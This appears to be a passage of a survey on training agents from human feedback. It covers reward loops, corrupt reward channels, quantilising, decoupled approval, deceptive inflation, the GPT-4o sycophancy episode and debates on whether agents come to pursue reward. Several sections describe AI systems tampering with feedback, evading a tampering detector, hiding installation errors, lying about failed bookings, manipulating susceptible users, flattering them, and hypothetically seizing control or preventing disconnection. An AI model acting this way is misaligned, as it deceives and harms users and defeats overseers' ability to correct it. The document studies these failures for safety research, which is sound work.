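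Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the tap earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives 1 instead of −1 for wetting the cloth. Under this learned function, staying at the tap earns 1 per step, and a full cycle earns only 101/102 ≈ 0.99. An error of 2 in one reward, small compared with the 100 for a clean table, therefore makes the robot wet the cloth forever.

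In general, Marklund and colleagues describe a faulty reward function as a mixture

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

where r is the true reward and V\* is a state's value, meaning how much reward the best policy can expect from there compared with its usual average. β is the share of value in the mixture. Adding a constant to r̂ or multiplying it by a positive number makes no difference. Their main theorem says that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the policy that maximises r̂ will stay in the instrumental state for ever if M is large enough and ε small enough.

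In the theorem, the amount of mixture needed to ruin a task depends on the task. β has to be slightly over 2% when M = 100 and ε = 0.01, and almost 13% when M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The danger is greatest when the agent can reach the highly rewarded state only rarely, but can return at will to a state that leads there and has a well below average reward of its own.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this mixture of reward and value. Someone who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, even if neither contains real success. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that people count only the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by where they lead, the model learns the value V\* and not the true reward, even from unlimited data. With longer clips,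 it learns a mixture of the two.

The best evidence outside the three-state example comes from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the character climbed the ladder, and an agent that trained on it stayed at the top rung. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical artificial therapist treating a patient who repeatedly washes their hands. The patient has to resist the urge for increasingly long periods. A system that earned reward for each short period of resistance might keep prompting short ones, since a cured patient would stop coming. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that learned rewards in real tasks are unlikely to follow their formula exactly.

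### Praise that stops when behaviour becomes routine

The people who trained the cartoon dog gave smaller rewards as it improved. They may have been getting bored or expecting more of it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. In the first two rounds, some dogs cut straight across the green squares, some took a safe detour and some took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour.

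All dogs took the same first step in that round, and the experimenters compared the feedback for that step on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. Boredom might make feedback weaker or rarer, but it wouldn't turn praise into criticism. The true reward for the step was the same each time, so no fixed reward for it could reproduce all three responses.

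MacGlashan and colleagues propose reading this feedback as an *advantage*, which is the difference between the value of an action and the value of the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here π is the agent's current policy, and V is the average value of the actions it would choose. Suppose crossing the garden is worth 0, the detour 6 and the direct path 10. For a dog that always crosses the garden, the detour has an advantage of +6. Once the dog always takes the detour, that advantage is 0, so a trainer who follows this rule stops responding. Once the dog has learned the direct path, the detour's advantage is −4.

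The experiment supports this only in part. Dogs that repeated their usual detour would have received feedback near zero if this were fully right, but people criticised them about as much as the dogs that had got worse. Participants seem to have judged the dog partly by its past behaviour and partly by the route they wanted.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, is a policy-gradient method that uses the person's feedback in place of the sum of later rewards. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to one that small changes cannot improve. The trainer can't see the policy and has to judge it from the agent's behaviour. Ho and colleagues' participants did this well in a simple task, where their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93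 with its actual ability.

To handle delay, COACH applies feedback to an action from a fixed number of steps earlier and, more weakly, to the actions before it. The test robot, a TurtleBot with a camera, acted every 33 milliseconds, and the delay was set to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For an ordinary reward of +1 or −1, the weight given to earlier actions halved with about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For a special reward of +4, it halved only over almost four minutes, so the reward could strengthen a long sequence of actions at once.

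The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were fairly simple, such as following a pink ball. For the fourth, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when close, then taught it to do the same with a cylinder, and the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder, then gave it a reward of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

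TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to how it treats weaker praise. They first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove off. If the predicted reward was 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a reward of 1 would lower the prediction for staying, possibly below 3. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

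These results show what a skilled trainer can do with COACH, but the only trainer was one of its designers, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. People who don't know the algorithm may train less consistently.

### Comparing ratings from the same few seconds

Another remedy for changing standards is to avoid comparing feedback from different times. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the ratings of GUIDE's 50 trainers and found that similar-looking behaviour often received very different scores, which they attribute to rising expectations. Their plots show that the scores were inconsistent, but not whether this came from a gradual change or ordinary noise.

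Ji and Chen divide the ratings into five-second windows of ten ratings each and turn each window into 45 pairwise comparisons. Two ratings that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. Suppose a trainer gives two behaviours scores of 0.6 and 0.2 in the first minute, and 0.1 and −0.3 in the eighth. The scores have fallen, but the difference is 0.4 both times. A reward model that learns from comparisons within each window is therefore trained on the same preference both times, whereas one that predicts the scores is trained on conflicting scores for each behaviour.

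The resulting reward models guided agents better than GUIDE's imitated ratings when the trainer's feedback was good. Combining all the trainers' models worked more reliably, and in the harder tasks it beat a reward designed by experts. But combining models only helps with differences between individual trainers, so if most of them praised the agent for looking busy, the combined model would reward that too.

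### Reward, label or advantage

The methods described so far treat a click as a reward to accumulate, a label that marks an action as right, or an advantage. Advise treats it as a label. TAMER is harder to classify. It maximises predicted human reward, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups it with methods that replace the task's reward. But it considers only the next action, so it uses that prediction much like a graded label.

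| Reading | Suits a person who | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Clicks only for the final result | Clicks for progress make a loop profitable |
| Action label | Judges every action by a fixed standard | The person clicks only for results, or the standard changes |
| Advantage | Clicks for improvement and stops once it is routine | The person misjudges the agent's habits, or the agent reuses old clicks |

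In the ring of four squares, an agent that treats clicks as labels goes straight to the goal, because at D the person clicks only for the step to the goal. In the corridor, labels give no guidance before the last square. An agent that treats clicks as rewards can carry the value of the goal back to the start there, if false clicks are rare enough or the agent corrects for them.

Labels also become outdated. If a trainer approves of the detour ten times and then starts to want the direct path, Advise needs ten disapprovals to return to even odds. COACH responds to the new standard immediately, but it can't safely learn from stored clicks. Praise for the detour meant that it was better than crossing the garden, and replaying that praise to an agent that already takes the direct path would make the agent's behavior worse.

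Treating an advantage as a reward to accumulate sometimes works. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and others, which shows that the best policy stays the same if the reward is exactly the advantage relative to the best behaviour. Every wrong step then has a negative reward and every right step has zero, so an agent can't gain reward by going in circles. But in their experiments, agents did poorly when the learned advantages were only approximate. A small positive error on each step of a loop is enough to make circling worthwhile again.

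Developers can tell people how the agent will interpret their clicks, and trainers adapt to some extent. But Knox and Stone recommend choosing an interpretation that fits how people already give feedback, since even after instruction and practice, some may find it unnatural to avoid creating any loop of actions whose rewards add up to more than zero.

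## Errors the agent can bring about

When a robot hides crumbs under a plate and the person then clicks, the click is a mistake that the robot can cause again. In the ring of four squares, by contrast, the person meant every click, and the agent went in circles because of how it added them up. Training pushes an agent towards whatever earns the most clicks, including the few situations in which people click when they shouldn't, so a rare error of this kind can do more harm than a frequent random one.

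### One place in a hundred

Suppose the robot can work from any of 100 places around a large table and stay at any of them. At the best place, 90% of its strokes clean something and earn a click. At one other place, a reflection makes the table look freshly wiped whatever the robot does, so the person clicks at every step, although the true reward there is always zero. The person makes no mistakes anywhere else.

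A robot that moves at random spends 1% of its time at the reflection and receives about one false click per 100 steps. Someone who checks 200 of these steps will find two false clicks on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. The robot receives 1 click per step at the reflection and 0.9 at the best place, so after training it goes to the reflection and stays there. Every click is then false, and the true reward is zero.

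Now suppose there is no reflection, but the person is distracted and accidentally clicks for 20% of the strokes that clean nothing. The best place earns 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 clicks per step, and doing nothing earns 0.2. The robot learns more slowly but still ends up at the best place.

Correcting for the average error rate doesn't help with the reflection. With h = 1 and f = 0.01, the corrected reward for a click is (1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) = 1, so the reflection remains the most rewarding place.

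A robot with a high discount factor γ will also go a long way to reach the reflection. At γ = 0.99, staying at the reflection is worth 100 and staying at the best place is worth 90, so moving is worthwhile from up to ten steps away, even if the robot earns nothing on the way. At γ = 0.999, the limit is 105 steps. The robot has to discover the reflection first, but exploration makes this likely. If 1% of behaviours exploit an error, an agent that tries behaviours at random has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 attempts.

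### Corrupt rewards as a formal problem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe such cases with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. This is an ordinary decision process plus a corruption function C, which determines what the agent observes in each state s:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Here Ṙ(s) is the true reward, R̂(s) is the observed reward, and both lie between 0 and 1. In a state without corruption, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C_s turns every reward into 1. The definition also covers a program for a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race.

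Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the highest possible regret. The long version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the full proof, which pairs each possible world with another where the good states are bad and the bad states are good. The corruption functions also differ, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. For example, a robot that suspects its reward for being in the shower is false can't solve the problem by baking cakes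 instead, because the reward for baking might be the false one.

The agent can learn only if the corruption is limited in some way. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers can guarantee correct rewards in certain safe states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but rejected this because it fails in all their examples, including the shower, which gives the highest possible reward for something worthless.

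Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with only a few corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward has nearly the highest possible regret, even though it can reach any state, stay there, and choose from many good states. An agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It goes to a state with the observed reward that most likely indicates a good state, and stays there. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes there will reveal the mistake. Treating clicks as evidence, as Advise does, therefore does not by itself protect an agent from this error.

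### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the reward for being in the shower only while it is in the shower, where the sensor doesn't work. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy, *decoupled feedback*, lets an agent learn the reward for one state while it is in another. In the kitchen, for example, the robot could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful.

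If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can determine a state's true reward from a single report from a safe state, or from the majority of reports from more than 2q different states. The majority is correct because at most q of those reports can be wrong and the correct ones all agree. For example, if at most one state is corrupt, reports from three different states are enough.

The guarantee assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives the feedback, not on what the feedback is about. A short circuit in the shower fits this assumption. The reflection on the table fits it only if the person can look at the table from another angle. If the robot sends photographs that all show the reflection, every report contains the same mistake.

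Everitt and colleagues expect careful human evaluations in a safe place and stories about what people value to meet the condition, because an agent can use them to learn about any state from almost any other. They are less confident about learning by watching an expert. The expert's actions mostly provide information about states close to the current one, so there may be too few independent reports to outweigh those from a corrupt state.

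### Choosing at random among good options

The second remedy, a *quantilising* agent, needs no extra feedback. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2016. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there, even if another state has a higher observed reward.

Suppose that ten of 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and that one of the ten is corrupt. With δ = 0.9, the agent picks one of the nine good states with probability 0.9, so its average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is an example of Everitt and colleagues' general result. If high rewards are common enough, and δ is set to 1 − √(q/|S|), where |S| is the number of states, the average regret per step is at most

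$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With 1% of states corrupt, this comes to 0.19. But the robot at the large table has only one good place with a reward of 0.9. If no other place reaches that level, a quantilising robot goes to the reflection half the time, so its average true reward is 0.45.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld with 25 tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

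| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents observed about as much reward as Q-learning but collected over 70 times as much true reward. Their true rewards were close to 0.72, the average for an agent that chooses at random among four goal tiles and the corrupt one. Quantilising makes the worst outcome less likely but doesn't reduce the harm when it happens. The agents' true reward varied a great deal between runs, presumably because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed there.

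Softmax Q-learning also acts at random, but it does so at every step and favours actions with higher estimated values, so it keeps returning to the corrupt tile. Quantilising works because it ignores differences among the highest rewards, where corruption has the most influence. If corrupt states occurred purely by chance, this randomness would not help.

Most tasks don't let an agent earn reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that chooses among whole policies, but it must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

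### Asking about one action while taking another

An agent may also be able to interfere with the feedback itself, for example by pressing the person's button. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) apply decoupling to this problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks the person about the other. The training program uses the answer only to make the queried action more or less likely.

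Suppose the agent can either work or tamper with its ratings, and does each half the time. The person rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers on half of the steps whichever action it asks about. It therefore receives an average rating of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering. Working is still rated 1 higher, the same difference as in the person's own ratings.

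In a policy-gradient method, the extra term disappears from the average update for the same reason. If δ(s, k) is the person's true rating of query k and c is the amount that tampering adds, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

because c doesn't depend on k, and the gradient of log π averages zero over the policy's own choices. As in TAMER, the agent also considers only the current rating (γ = 0).

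Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing them. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback differs from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

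| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

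Most of the improvement came from having agents consider only the current rating. Agents with ordinary approval didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered with any they came across on the way to an apple. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on examples to recognise tampering. It missed no cases when Uesato and colleagues tested it on another standard agent. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, and it eventually tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A detector's accuracy on existing behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once an agent trains against it.

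The method relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that tampering changes the ratings of all queries by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this often fails, for instance if an action raises only its own rating. A robot would break this assumption if it persuaded the person that hiding crumbs was a good way to clean. The second is that the person can accurately judge an action the agent hasn't taken, which is harder for "move the arm three centimetres to the left" than for "hide the crumbs under the plate". In the experiments, a network that had trained on the true reward gave the ratings over about 100 million steps, which is more ratings than any person could give.

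### A person who sees only part of what happens

An agent can cause errors in feedback without tampering if the person can't see what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees only some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the agent by the reward they expect under that belief. Users of chat assistants are often in this position, because they see the answer but not the web pages or error messages behind it. The person in this model reasons well and applies a fixed standard, so all the systematic errors come from missing information.

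In the main example, an AI assistant has to install two programs, and the person reads a log of the results. The first installation works. The assistant can try the second and let any error appear in the log, try it and hide any error, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects training. Suppose a successful second installation is worth 1, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the installation 0. The installation succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention the second program, the person thinks there is a probability p that the assistant hid a failure, so the log seems worth −6p. The table gives the true average value of each choice and its apparent value to a trusting person and a suspicious one.

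| Choice | True value | Apparent value, p = 0.1 | Apparent value, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, show errors | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Try, hide errors | −2.5 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| Skip | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

The best choice is to skip the second program. But a reward model trained on the trusting person's judgements learns the apparent values, so the assistant learns to hide errors, which is the worst of the three choices. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an assistant earns more reward by making the person overestimate its work.

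Suspicion doesn't solve the problem. The assistant learns from the suspicious person's judgements to try the installation openly, even though this usually isn't worth the risk, because skipping it looks so much like a cover-up. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the assistant gives up true reward to keep the person from underestimating it. In their own example, an installation leaves no message when it succeeds, and the assistant learns to produce a long log that the person doesn't want to read. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

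Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such judgements produces a policy that isn't truly the best and rejects one that is, at least one of these two failures must occur. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.

If the training program were given what the person believes after each possible log, it could take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person in four versions of their examples. Standard training failed in all four, and the adjusted method found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. No algorithm can remove the limit behind the remaining failure. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the person's judgements determine only the average value of the two cases, and the reward for each separately could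 be almost anything. Nobody knows a real person's beliefs in this detail, so it is simpler to show the evaluator more of what happened.

### Models that learn which users to please

The same problem can arise if developers train language models directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. It learned over several rounds from conversations that had received especially positive or negative feedback.

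In one setting, the model had to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users reacted badly when told of an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and approved of answers that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such answers despite its safety training.

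Real users would often reject such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users susceptible to it. The model received a short description of each user and could infer from it whether they were easily influenced or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

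A small calculation shows why training can favour treating susceptible users differently. Suppose every conversation ends in a rating of +1 or −1, susceptible users approve only of encouragement, and the others approve only of sound advice. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of earns 1. The average gain over sound advice is only 0.04 per conversation, but the model earns more every time a susceptible user appears.

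Such behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users will see about two susceptible users. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix safety examples into the training data, where they made up as much as 75% of the total. This improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The second was to use a separate language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about success, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to flag as harmful. In other settings, the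 model became harmful by learning from borderline cases that the judge had not removed.

The results show that a model can learn to exploit susceptible users even when they are rare. How common such users are remains unknown, because the simulated users approved of harmful answers on instructions from Williams and colleagues. Paid evaluators are a somewhat safer source of feedback in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share.

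*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found in experiments with human evaluators that standard training can teach models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right. In a further experiment, the model received a reward only for correct answers or programs that passed all their tests. This reduced the incentive to mislead and made its answers more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, because people didn't recognise some of the right answers as right. On the factual questions, nothing in this reward encouraged good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

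### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT showed a milder form of this problem in spring 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

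The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI explains that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who likes a flattering answer rates it straight away, before finding out whether the advice was good.

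How much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report training the same model without that reward. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other automatic tests looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users and measured their reactions, partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The reactions were positive, but this test had the same weakness as the new reward, because a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it. The company later called this the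 wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to delay a release.

Users can't be relied on to correct the problem, because they may not notice it, and if they blame themselves for a bad answer, they have no reason to give it a thumbs-down. In the experiment described in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with chatbots that were either more or less sycophantic. Most didn't notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One participant who did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. Another thought the chatbot had suggested no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions.

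Warning users may help, but only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a user who becomes more and more confident in a false belief while talking to a chatbot. A simulated user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiraled much less often than one who didn't know, but still did so sometimes. Extreme sycophancy was easier to resist, because the user soon noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot.

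## What an agent trained on faulty clicks comes to pursue

If users' thumbs-up ratings taught GPT-4o to flatter them, it is still unclear whether the model picked up a habit of flattering or learned to work out what each user would approve of. The same question applies to any agent that learns from a person who makes mistakes. After training, it may aim at the task, the click, or something else that happened to accompany both. Here, aiming at something means continuing to choose whatever brings it about, even in new circumstances. It doesn't require feelings or conscious wishes.

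### Two robots and four situations

Suppose two table-cleaning robots have finished training. One aims for a clean table and the other aims for clicks. Each gets one opportunity to act at a time and can take it or do nothing, which earns no click. Both can predict how the person will respond.

| Opportunity | Person's response | Robot that aims at a clean table | Robot that aims at clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
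| Good: wipe the table in full view | Click | Wipes, earns 1 | Wipes, earns 1 |
| Good: wipe under a plate, where nobody looks | Silence | Wipes, earns 0 | Does nothing, earns 0 |
| Bad: push the crumbs under a plate | Click | Does nothing, earns 0 | Hides them, earns 1 |
| Bad: smear the crumbs across the table | Silence | Does nothing, earns 0 | Does nothing, earns 0 |

As long as the person clicks only for good behaviour, the robots act alike. They also earn the same when the person misses a click, although only one of them wipes under the plate. A false click is the only mistake here that gives one robot more reward than the other. But if wiping uses energy, a missed click also favours the robot that leaves the dirt.

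One wrong belief can cause both kinds of mistake. Someone who thinks a clean table must smell of lemon will withhold the click from a clean table that doesn't and give it to a dirty one that does. Slips of the thumb are different because neither robot can predict them. They would still distinguish the two aims in the corridor, because only an agent that aimed at clicks would wander there.

### Predicting the evaluator

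Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argues that when evaluators make mistakes, a model that predicts their judgments earns more reward than an honest one. She imagines a company that uses human feedback and automatic scores to train a model on many kinds of task, until it can do scientific research by itself. By then, the model knows a great deal about its own training and what its evaluators believe. Such a model trained by the medieval Catholic Church would have earned more reward for denying that the Earth goes round the Sun than for affirming it.

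In the winning strategy, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", the model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators and departs from what they intended whenever that gets more reward. An honest model can do as well only if training never includes a situation in which it could see that dishonesty would get more reward. In the table, the honest robot ties with the other one only if neither ever gets a chance to hide crumbs.

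Better evaluators don't necessarily remove the incentive to exploit evaluators' mistakes. A company could let a model talk to people who believe the Earth is flat while better-informed people judge its honesty. But at some point the company will run out of better-informed people, and the model can act as if the best available judges were always watching, then exploit whatever they miss. Taking back a reward after discovering a trick has a similar weakness, because it teaches the model to avoid tricks that people might discover later, which may not be all of them.

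Cotra argues that such a model would probably seize control from humans once it could. She assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training keeps working, and that companies take only basic precautions. She makes the assumptions about racing and precautions to simplify the argument, not because she is sure they are true. Her conclusion also depends on people losing track of what the model does after its release, so it does not follow from faulty feedback alone.

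The argument about the training game is about how a model would behave, and in the discussion below the essay, Cotra says she takes no position on whether the model would value reward for its own sake. A model with some other long-term aim might also collect as much reward as possible, because a high score makes future models more likely to resemble it.

Some researchers think training might favour honesty even if it earns slightly less reward, since keeping up a lie takes effort. Cotra replies that people do lie when enough depends on it, as undercover agents do, and she expects evaluators' blind spots to make lying earn much more than honesty. Some also hope that a model will learn early on not to cheat, while it is still too clumsy to avoid being caught, and will keep the lesson. Cotra doubts this too, because a language model has read about reinforcement learning before it receives any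 rewards, so it may never go through that clumsy stage.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that a capable agent will normally come to aim at reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. In the table, such an agent would rather hide the crumbs than wipe under the plate.

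The policy-gradient formula helps explain his view. The reward only scales the update to the policy. The policy chooses actions based on the state, which need not contain information about clicks. When a click follows a good wipe, the update strengthens whatever processing led to the wipe, such as recognising crumbs and reaching for them, but it doesn't automatically add a desire for clicks.

Turner gives the example of an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person rewards it by pressing a button. Later, the agent works out what the button does and could press it itself. Pressing it would make the agent more likely to press it again, but the agent's decisions come from processing that training strengthened for dealing with rubbish. Unless the agent has pressed the button before, none of that processing favours pressing it. An agent that plans ahead might avoid the button, because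 pressing it could make the agent stop putting rubbish away.

Training selects agents for high reward, but an agent can end up aiming at neither the reward nor the task. Turner points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people mostly aim at other things. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for aiming at reward, at the goal and at red objects. Cotra describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect gems that were always yellow, and afterwards went for yellow objects instead of gems.

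When clicks are faulty, reward no longer matches the task perfectly. In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano calls a perfect match an extremely strong condition and doubts that an agent would learn to aim at the task without it. Lukas Finnveden adds that small, constant errors may matter more than a rare chance to seize the reward button. If human raters are always slightly off, an agent can almost always earn a little more reward by working out which action they will reward.

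This is the strongest objection to Turner's view when a human is clicking, because people's errors are frequent and often predictable. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, accepts that higher reward favours the agent that predicts the rater, other things being equal. But developers also use regularisation, which penalises some solutions, usually the more complex ones, and this penalty could outweigh a small difference in reward. So the result depends partly on how large and how common the errors are.

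The agent also has to come across the errors. Wei Dai imagines an agent that can see its reward as a number and tries, out of curiosity, to raise it. Training might then reinforce that attempt. Quintin Pope replies that training cannot reinforce something the agent never tries. Turner accepts a commenter's story in which an agent first learns to be honest, then realises that tricking people would earn reward and change its values, and so avoids such tricks. Daniel Filan doubts that the agent would avoid them. Complicated tasks also reward agents for trying new things, which would push this agent towards subtle manipulation.

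### Wanting the button pressed

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns a policy without learning to predict how the world will respond. Agents that use Q-learning or TAMER, by contrast, choose the action with the highest predicted reward, so they pursue clicks by design, within the range of their predictions.

Byrnes is mainly interested in agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it, as he thinks the human brain does. In the discussion of Turner's essay, he prefers the weaker claim that such an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If its first rewards arrive only when it finishes the task, it may come to pursue finishing the task, reward, or both.

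The agent could also come to want the button pressed. Suppose the table-cleaning robot can see the person's hand, and every press comes just before a reward. The robot learns to value the press, much as a dog learns to value the sound of a clicker because food follows. A few presses might be enough, since an agent that can plan doesn't need thousands of repetitions to work out how to get a reward again. The robot would then clean the table because the person had promised to press the button, and it would value the press just as much if it had only hidden the crumbs.

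The person could get useful work out of the robot as long as it had no easier way to get the button pressed. This would be a terrible way to control a much more capable agent, because deceiving the person, threatening them or taking the button would serve the agent's aim as well as cleaning would. The agent would also have a reason to stop anyone from disconnecting the button.

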